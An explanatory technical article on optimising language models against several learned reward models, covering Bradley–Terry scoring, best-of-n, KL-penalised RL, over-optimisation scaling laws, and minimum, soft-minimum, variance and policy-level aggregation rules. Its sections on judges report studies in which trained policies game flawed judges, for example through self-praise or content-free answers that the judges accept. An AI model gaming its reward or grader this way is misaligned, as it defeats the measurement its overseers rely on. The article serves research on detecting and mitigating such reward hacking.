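# Optimising against the minimum or maximum of several learned reward models

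## Reward models, judges and over-optimisation

Optimising against the minimum of several reward models is a way to train or steer a language model when no single measure of quality can be fully trusted. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, ideally a higher one for responses that people would prefer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, and to pick the best of several drafts. But the scores are learned approximations of quality and contain errors. With enough optimisation, the top-scoring responses are increasingly those the network has overrated. One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and use only the lowest score they give each response. How much this helps depends on how a single model fails.

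### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks the better one. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer with a single output, the score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, turns scores into probabilities of preference:

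$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

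where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so the data leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. The fit is far from perfect even on ordinary text. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put agreement among human annotators at 60–75%, and the reward models they trained predicted held-out comparisons about as well.

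A judge needs no such training. It is a general language model prompted to grade responses, often with a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer, and its mark replaces the reward model's score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the mark as a sum of true quality, a bias that depends on the response, and random noise. The same split can describe a reward model's score. Noise tends to average out over many gradings, but the bias remains, and an optimiser can raise the score by producing responses whose bias is positive.

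### Two ways of optimising against a score

Optimisation acts on the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Best-of-$n$ sampling does this without changing the model's weights. The policy produces $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If $u$ is a response's score percentile, from 0 to 1, among all the responses the policy might give, then $u$ is uniformly distributed for a single draw. For the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1. At $n = 50$, the chosen response comes from the top 5% of scores with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, so the reward model's accuracy in ranking the ordinary responses below that range hardly matters.

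To compare amounts of optimisation, researchers measure how far the new policy has moved from the original, or reference, policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new policy keeps producing responses that the old one would almost never have produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

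For best-of-n, averaging the logarithm of $n u^{n-1}$ gives $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats at $n = 16$ and about 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper bound on the divergence, although much of the literature treats it as exact. Their counterexample has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. At most, best-of-n returns the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close when each response is so improbable that the $n$ draws rarely repeat, as with long texts.

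Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. The usual objective rewards a high score and charges for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and its solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes a line. Moving the score inside the logarithm turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments coincide. A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A lead that comes from a scoring error has exactly the same effect as a real one. Nobody can sum over all possible responses to get $Z(x)$,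 so in practice algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) climb towards $\pi^*$ by small gradient steps, and may stop well short of it.

### The gold-model experiments

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it directly would take a great many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and measured the gold score at every stage.

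The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, so the whole gain is lost at four times the divergence that gave the best result. Gao and colleagues chose that form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and found that it still held at $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between gold score and divergence and acted much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues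 warn that this finding may be sensitive to settings. In a similar design with a quarter of the labels flipped, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation against a single reward model, which clearly reduced performance.

Why should the gold score fall, and not just level off? Gao and colleagues work through the simplest model of error, in which the score is true quality plus independent Gaussian noise. If quality is Gaussian too, a response that scores $s$ above average has an expected quality of

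$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

above average. With equal variances half of every apparent gain is real, and more selection never hurts. So plain noise explains disappointment but not decline. Decline needs errors that get worse at the top, as when a reward model has learned that longer answers are better and the policy moves on to lengths the training data never contained. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a neat version for questions with checkable answers. Best-of-n is then a race between the highest-scoring correct responses and the highest-scoring incorrect ones, and if both sets of scores are Gaussian, the incorrect side can win at large $n$ simply because its scores are more spread out.

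### Newer measurements, and the shape of the curve

The 2022 curves have aged fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without any separate reward model, and it halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. (A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the logarithm itself may not be special.)

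Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. Their question was how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, with independent Gaussian gold scores of standard deviation $\sigma_g$, the gain of any policy with a KL budget $K$ is at most

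$$\sigma_g\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Past a certain point extra divergence buys nothing unless the data grow too, and the data enter only through a logarithm. In the experiments the peak gold gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest reward model, against 0.571 for a straight line in $M$). Plain $\log M$ fitted that model almost equally well, at 0.990. Either way the returns are meagre: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%.

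In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) treat true quality as a function $t(u)$ of the reward model's percentile $u$ and study how its average changes as selection pressure grows. They prove that this average has at most one interior extremum if more pressure always shifts weight towards higher percentiles and the derivative of the log density with respect to pressure increases with $u$. Best-of-n meets both conditions, so its average true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

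They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For $t(u) = u - u^{10} + 0.5\,u^{100}$, the average under best-of-n is 0.41 at $n = 1$, 0.53 at $n = 3$, 0.31 at $n = 55$ and 0.46 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a classical result about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that varies with the optimisation pressure. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if $t$ is monotone or has a single peak. That covers the case people worry about most, where a reward model ranks most responses well but misranks those it scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues created such a case by reversing the relation between score and quality in the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about $n = 50$, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen temperature beat best-of-n by 10% in true reward.

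### Optimising against judges

Judges fail under the same pressure, sometimes with very little of it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) applied best-of-16 to 1,920 candidate programs, using judges that had no reference answer, and checked the programs with unit tests. Under a strict grading instruction, judge scores exceeded the test results by 0.588 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.378 for one with 8 billion. No training took place, so these gaps came from selection alone and not from a model learning to deceive the judge. Judges from two other model families tended to reject too much under the strict instruction, but strongly inflated scores when one word was changed from strict to lenient.

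With reinforcement learning, the policy can go further and make the overrated responses common. Wang and colleagues gave a judge a known flaw by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against it and tracked the clean score separately. In six of eight settings, the judge's score rose while the clean score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the policy started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 with the clean judge, but ended at 36.1 with the judge that rewarded self-praise. The divergence began between step 68 and step 478, and began earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. The experiment is evidence about how a policy responds to a flawed judge, but because the flaws were artificial, it doesn't show how often real judges have them.

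Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws the judges already had, namely a readiness to accept certain answers with no content. The base policy gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues artificially raised the rate by fine-tuning it before training against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, all 12 on hard prompts, where an accepted trick is often the only response in its group to earn any reward. In all 12, the first pattern to take over had the highest product of the rate at which the policy produced it and the rate at which the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this pattern in only six. A judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (0.979 against 0.933) was exploited in all three of its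 hard-prompt runs, and the other in one.

An error in one reward model may not be shared by the others. If five judges each wrongly accepted some pattern 60% of the time, independently of one another, and a response earned reward only when all five accepted it, the pattern would be rewarded about 8% of the time. The policy would then have far less opportunity to learn it. Coste and colleagues argue that when the objective is the lowest score, a single ensemble member that does not overestimate is enough to prevent over-optimisation. The 8% figure assumes independent errors, though, and Gao and colleagues had already noted substantial correlation between reward models.

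## Minimum, maximum, mean and soft minimum of several scores

With $k$ reward models, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has $k$ scores, $r_1(x,y)$ to $r_k(x,y)$. An aggregation rule combines them into the single number that an optimiser needs. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest combined score, and reinforcement learning replaces $r(x,y)$ in the objective with the combined score.

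### The rules

Coste and colleagues compared three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Leaving out $x$ and $y$, these are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda s^2 \quad\text{with}\quad s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

Under the mean, a policy still gains from responses that a single member overrates. If one of five members scores a response 10 points too high, the combined score is 2 points too high. The minimum removes that gain if at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. However, a single member that underrates a good response can give it a low combined score, and Coste and colleagues warn that such caution can reduce performance. The variance rule penalises responses on which the members disagree, and someone has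 to choose the penalty's weight $\lambda$.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, $\bar r - s$, in *Helping or Herding?*. The maximum, $r_{\max} = \max_i r_i$, needs no separate theory because it equals $-\min_i(-r_i)$.

The soft minimum is a smooth compromise between the mean and the minimum:

$$r_{\text{soft}} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

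The temperature $\beta > 0$ has the same units as the scores. Let $m$ be the lowest score. No term in the sum exceeds $e^{-m/\beta}$, so neither does the average, and therefore $r_{\text{soft}} \ge m$. But the sum contains the term $e^{-m/\beta}$ itself, so the average is at least $e^{-m/\beta}/k$, and taking $-\beta\log$ of that gives the other side:

$$\min_i r_i \;\le\; r_{\text{soft}} \;\le\; \min_i r_i + \beta \log k.$$

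For five members at $\beta = 0.1$, the soft minimum is thus at most 0.16 above the true minimum. By Jensen's inequality, it also never exceeds the mean. Some formulas omit the $1/k$, which lowers the result by $\beta\log k$ for every response. This doesn't change the ranking of responses or the optimal policy, but the result no longer approaches the mean at high temperature. The soft minimum is also smooth, which helps gradient methods because they have trouble with the true minimum where two members tie for the lowest score.

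### The soft minimum as an adversary's choice

The formula looks like a convenient trick, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from a small game. Imagine an adversary who decides how much weight $q_i$ each member gets and wants the weighted score to be low. The weights start equal, at $1/k$, and the adversary pays $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence from that starting point:

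$$\min_{q}\;\left\{\sum_i q_i r_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log(k\,q_i)\right\}.$$

Define the weights $w_i = e^{-r_i/\beta} / \sum_j e^{-r_j/\beta}$. Putting the scores inside the logarithm turns the expression in braces into

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,w) \;-\; \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

The proof of the optimal policy in the previous section used the same step. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $q = w$, which leaves the soft minimum. The adversary therefore gives exponentially more weight to lower scores, to a degree set by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for moving the weights keeps them almost equal, and the result is close to the mean. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the penalty disappears, all the weight goes to the member with the lowest score, and the result becomes the minimum.

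The variance rule is also a special case of the soft minimum. Suppose the $k$ scores are a sample from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the adversary tilts the whole distribution. The average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is then $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, so the soft minimum is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$. For any other distribution, these are only the first two terms of a series. The next term, $\kappa_3/6\beta^2$, depends on the third central moment $\kappa_3$, which measures asymmetry.

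The game's $\beta$ sets how much to distrust the reward models, and it need not be related to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty, which sets how far the policy may move from its reference. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this but set the two equal for simplicity, so $\lambda$ can no longer be chosen separately. This has large effects when the KL penalty is weak. Coste and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.01 with the variance rule in PPO. Tying the two at that weight would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, whereas the best $\lambda$ in their best-of-n runs was 0.5. The soft minimum would also be nearly identical to the hard minimum, since for five members the two can differ by at most 0.016.

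If member $i$ were the only reward model, the optimal policy would multiply a response's probability by $e^{r_i/\beta}$, up to normalisation. With several members, the multiplier is the geometric mean of these factors if the policy optimises the mean score, and their harmonic mean if it optimises the soft minimum with its temperature tied to $\beta$. For two members with factors of 100 and 1, the geometric mean is 10 and the harmonic mean is about 2.

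### Eight members against two

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the rules with an ensemble of ten in which eight members rate a suspect response highly and two flag it. Suppose the eight score it 2 and the two score it −1, while a second response gets 0.8 from eight members and 3.8 from two. Both responses have a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 1.44, but the outliers are below the mean for the first response and above it for the second.

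| | Eight at 2, two at −1 | Eight at 0.8, two at 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| Soft minimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Variance rule, $\lambda = 1/2$ | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Soft minimum, $\beta = 0.25$ | −0.60 | 0.86 |
| Variance rule, $\lambda = 2$ | −1.48 | −1.48 |

At $\beta = 1$ the adversary puts 83% of the weight on the two members that flagged the first response, up from 20%. At $\beta = 0.25$ it puts nearly all of the weight on them. The soft minimum is still 0.40 above the lowest score, because for small $\beta$ the gap is about $\beta\log(k/j)$, where $j$ is the number of members that share the lowest score (here two).

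The variance rule cannot tell the two responses apart. For the first, it is too lenient at $\beta = 1$ and too harsh at $\beta = 0.25$, where it falls to −1.48 although no member scored the response below −1. For the second, it is below every member at both settings. No adversary who merely reweights the members could produce such a value. (Hahami and colleagues divide the variance by $k-1$, not $k$, which pushes the first response down further, to 0.60 and −1.80.)

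They nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, arguing that a few scores give poor estimates of the series' higher terms. But they also note that with five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, so this seems a weak reason to prefer a rule built on the variance. Computing the soft minimum directly requires no series, and the result stays within the range of the scores. However, if the members are a sample from a wider distribution of possible reward models, the direct formula is too high on average, because a small sample tends to miss the low tail.

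A further defect of the variance rule is that raising one member's score can lower the result. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) gives a numerical example from finance, where investors have long traded off mean against variance. Applied to reward models, the example starts with a response that three members score −0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the variance rule gives it 0.31. If a second response gets the same scores except for a 2.4 from the third member, the mean rises by 0.4 but the penalty rises by 0.44, so the result falls to 0.27. An optimiser would choose the first response, although no member scores it higher than the second and one scores it lower.

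The derivative shows when this happens. Raising $r_i$ changes the variance rule at the rate

$$\frac{1}{k}\big(1 - 2\lambda(r_i - \bar r)\big),$$

which is negative once a member is more than $1/2\lambda$ above the mean. For the soft minimum the rate is the adversary's weight $w_i$, which is always positive. The mean minus the standard deviation fails in the same way as the variance rule, for any member more than one standard deviation above the mean. Černý and colleagues study a repaired criterion that may discard part of the highest values whenever this helps. In the example it would count the third score as 1.65 and return 0.33, so that the extra approval no longer does any harm.

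### A common zero

Nearly all these rules compare scores across members, but scores from separately trained reward models may not be comparable. Bradley–Terry training determines a member's scores only up to a constant $C(x)$ for each prompt $x$, so each member's zero point is arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that if these constants differ between members, the median and minimum of their scores are "meaningless".

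For example, suppose one reward model scores response A three points above response B, and a second scores B one point above A. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores does not change its fit to the data.

| | A | B | A, after adding 10 | B, after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| Second member | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
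| Soft minimum, $\beta = 1$ | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.69 | 2.69 |
| Variance rule, $\lambda = 1/2$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −11 | −2 |

The mean favours A both times, because adding a constant to a member's scores for a prompt shifts the mean for every response equally. The minimum, maximum and soft minimum switch to B. If the offset is large enough, the minimum reproduces one member's ranking and ignores the other's. Which member it follows is an accident of training and, worse, can differ from prompt to prompt.

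Eisenstein and colleagues remove the freedom during training. In the notation of the previous section, where $L(r)$ is the loss to minimise, they add a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each comparison:

$$L_{\text{centred}}(r) = L(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2\big], \qquad \eta > 0.$$

Eisenstein and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign in a likelihood to be maximised, but they clearly meant a minus sign, since their stated aim is to pull the sums towards zero. For a single pair, the sum depends on the offset and not on the difference, so the penalty sets the zero point halfway between the two scores without weakening the preference. On prompts outside the training data, the zero point is only as consistent as the networks' generalisation. Models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't have this offset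 problem, and they aggregate those models without adjustment.

A second remedy subtracts a reference score for the same prompt, without changing how the reward models are trained. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this because the arbitrary $C(x)$ distorts any non-linear transformation of a score, not only the minimum. For harmlessness, their reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 responses sampled from the starting model. They then sum $\log\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ over the reward models. If the judgements are independent given the response, this sum is the log-probability that the response beats the reference on every criterion.

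The transformed sum is related to the minimum. In their example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores add up to the same total, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. But the independence assumption suits separate properties better than several estimates of one property. With five identical reward models, the sum would count the same doubt five times, whereas the minimum would equal the score of any one of them.

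*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of several scores without using separate reward models. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy directly on the comparisons. The policy's implicit score for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. The method trains several policies on different parts of the data. It subtracts from each policy's score that policy's average score over responses to the same prompt that it was not trained on, then takes the minimum of the results.

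### A common unit

Members' scores can also differ in scale. In principle, the Bradley–Terry loss fixes the scale, since it ties each difference in score to a definite probability that one response is preferred. But an overconfident member spreads its scores too widely, and an ensemble may include judges that score from 1 to 10. These differences go unnoticed when each member is used alone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that finding the best response requires only the correct order, so any increasing transformation of quality will do. Two members can therefore rank responses equally well and still have scores unsuitable for taking a minimum over both.

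A difference in scale between members has opposite effects on the mean and the minimum. Suppose two members give independent Gaussian scores centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The wide member dominates the mean. But for a response to get a minimum of at least 2, it has to be in the top 2.3% for the narrow member and only in the top 42% for the wide one. Under strong selection, the wide member therefore only rules out roughly the half of the responses it scores lowest, and the narrow member largely determines which of the rest is chosen. The settings $\beta$ and $\lambda$ also depend on the unit of the scores, because doubling all scores doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance penalty.

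*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) corrects offset and scale together. It combines rewards for different criteria, between 5 and 17 rubric items per prompt in the main experiments, and is designed to prevent high scores on some from hiding failure on others. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. The method takes each criterion's scores, subtracts their group mean and divides by their group standard deviation, then combines the results across criteria with a soft minimum. Subtracting the mean removes any $C(x)$, because the whole group shares a prompt.

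Standardising has its own side effects. If one response in a group of 16 fails a pass-or-fail criterion, its standardised score is −3.87, and the other fifteen get +0.26. If fifteen fail, each of them gets only −0.26. The minimum therefore penalises a rare failure severely and a common one hardly at all, regardless of how much the criterion matters. Standardising also gives every criterion the same spread, even one on which the responses barely differ or one that measures nothing. When Montero and colleagues applied enough label noise to one criterion to make its marks random, it received 2.1 times an equal share of the weight under the hard minimum and 1.2 times under their soft minimum.

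### Uses of the maximum

Unlike the minimum, the maximum score favours responses that any one of the reward models overrates. This is sometimes intended, as in exploration, where the system can still collect new labels. A response of uncertain quality is then worth trying, because its label will either confirm the high score or correct it. This policy is usually called optimism in the face of uncertainty. It works only if the reward models are retrained on the new labels, since otherwise the maximum continues to reward the overrated responses.

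The soft maximum, $\beta\log\big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}\big)$, lies between $\max_i r_i - \beta\log k$ and $\max_i r_i$. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) uses the continuous version to value uncertain outcomes for an agent that gathers its own data. For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, this value is the mean plus $\sigma^2/2\beta$, so uncertainty adds a bonus. Hahami and colleagues derive the same formula with a Bayesian argument. They shift the scores so that none is positive, treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response with score $r$ is optimal, and average this probability over the possible scores. In this model too, uncertainty about a score raises its effective value. The soft minimum is pessimistic because it assumes an adversary, not because of uncertainty alone.

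RLHF methods that collect fresh labels in every round usually add optimism as a bonus instead of taking a maximum over members. The algorithm in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) refits the reward model to all comparisons collected so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty and optimises the next policy against the sum. *Avoiding $\mathbf{exp(R_{max})}$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes a variant that builds the bonus into the fit. Among reward functions that explain the comparisons about equally well, it favours one under which the best policy would score highest. This deliberately overestimates uncertain responses so that the policy tries them.

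The maximum has a quite different use when the scores measure harm. If $h_1$ to $h_k$ are estimates of how harmful a response is, caution means going by the largest of them, and

$$\min_y \max_i h_i(x,y) = -\max_y \min_i \big(-h_i(x,y)\big).$$

Minimising the largest harm score is the same problem as maximising the smallest negated harm score, so every result about the minimum also holds for the maximum with the signs reversed. Applying the minimum directly to harm scores selects the lowest, and therefore most lenient, estimate of harm in the ensemble.

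*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) defines the training objective max@k as the expected highest reward among $k$ responses sampled from the policy. The objective is meant to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing the policy to a few solutions it already finds easily. Its maximum is over responses scored by a single reward function, which is unrelated to taking the minimum or maximum of several reward models' scores for one response. Best-of-n against an ensemble combines the two operations by taking the minimum over the ensemble members for each response, and then the maximum of those minima over the $n$ responses.

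## Worst case per response and worst case per policy

An optimiser can take the worst case per response by giving each response the lowest score from any of the reward models. It can instead take the worst case per policy by averaging each reward model's scores over all the policy's responses and using the lowest average. The two rules can favour different policies, and they fail under different errors.

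Write $V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)]$ for member $i$'s average score over the prompts and the responses of policy $\pi$. The pointwise minimum values the policy at $\mathbb{E}[\min_i r_i]$, and the policy-level worst case values it at $\min_i V_i(\pi)$. The pointwise value is never larger. For any response and any member $j$, the lowest score is at most $r_j$. Averaging both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\min_i r_i] \le V_j(\pi)$. This holds for every $j$, including the member with the lowest average, so

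$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i r_i(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big].$$

The two sides are equal only if a single member gives the lowest score on practically every response the policy produces.

Suppose two reward models score three possible responses to a prompt.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Maximising the pointwise minimum selects C. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time scores 0 on that objective, but it averages 0.5 under both models, so its policy-level worst case is 0.5. No policy does better, because if C has probability $c$, the two averages sum to $1 - 0.2c$, and the lower one is at most $0.5 - 0.1c$.

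Under the pointwise rule, the adversary from the previous section sees the response before choosing a member. At the policy level, it must commit to one set of weights $q_i$ for all prompts and responses. A standard minimax theorem implies that, with a KL penalty, the best worst-case policy is also the best policy for one fixed weighted mean, $\sum_i q_i r_i$. So under the policy-level rule, a low score from one member doesn't necessarily rule out a response that another member overrates. If the example also includes a response D that gets 10 from Model 1 and 0 from Model 2, D's pointwise minimum is 0, so the pointwise rule gives it no credit for the 10. The best policy-level mixture gives D one time in eleven and B otherwise, which raises both models' average scores to 0.91.

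If Model 2 is right about everything, the 0.91 is correct, even if the 10 is a mistake. But suppose Model 1 overrates A, Model 2 overrates B, and both responses are worthless. Then the even mixture of A and B is worth 0, while C is still worth 0.4. For the pointwise minimum to be a safe estimate, at least one member must not overrate any given response, but that member can differ between responses. The policy-level worst case requires a single member that doesn't overrate the policy on average.

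In reinforcement learning, the policy-level rule is easy to approximate by scoring a batch with every member and training on the whole batch with the scores of the member whose average is lowest. The rule has kinks at policies where two averages tie, rather than at responses where two scores tie. The pointwise rule suits best-of-n better, because best-of-n chooses a single response to a single prompt.

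The same mathematics applies when the members represent groups of people with different tastes, but then no member is mistaken. The lowest average is the average reward of the worst-off group, and the mixture of A and B is a lottery that gives each group its favourite half the time. Optimising the pointwise minimum gives the compromise C every time.

### Reward functions consistent with the data

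Robust reward learning starts from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that the data don't rule out, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

A common choice for the uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$ is every reward function whose training loss $L(r)$ is within some tolerance of the best fit's. An ensemble is a crude, finite substitute for this set.

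*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers a probability distribution over the true reward from a reward function written by hand, rather than from comparisons. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. In the main example, a robot meets lava, which the designer never thought of. The written reward carries no information about lava, so the inferred reward functions disagree about it. The robot samples several of them and plans the route with the best worst-case reward, which avoids the lava.

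### The pessimism argument

Why should the worst case be a good guide to the truth? Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]$ the true value of a policy and $\underline{J}(\pi) = \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ its worst-case value. The argument has two premises:

1. The truth lies in the set, so $\underline{J}(\pi) \le J(\pi)$ for every policy.
2. The data cover some good policy $\pi^\circ$, so every reward function in the set gives $\pi^\circ$ nearly its true value.

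It follows that $\hat\pi$ is nearly as good as $\pi^\circ$:

$$J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^\circ) - \underline{J}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^\circ) - \underline{J}(\pi^\circ) \;=\; \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\circ}[r^* - r].$$

The first inequality uses premise 1, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value of all policies. The final bound depends only on errors about $\pi^\circ$. If the optimiser had used a single estimate $\hat r$, the bound would also include $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]$, the amount by which $\hat r$ overestimates the reward of the policy selected using it. Pessimism removes this term, which represents over-optimisation. The same proof works for the pointwise minimum, but the bound is looser because that minimum is lower.

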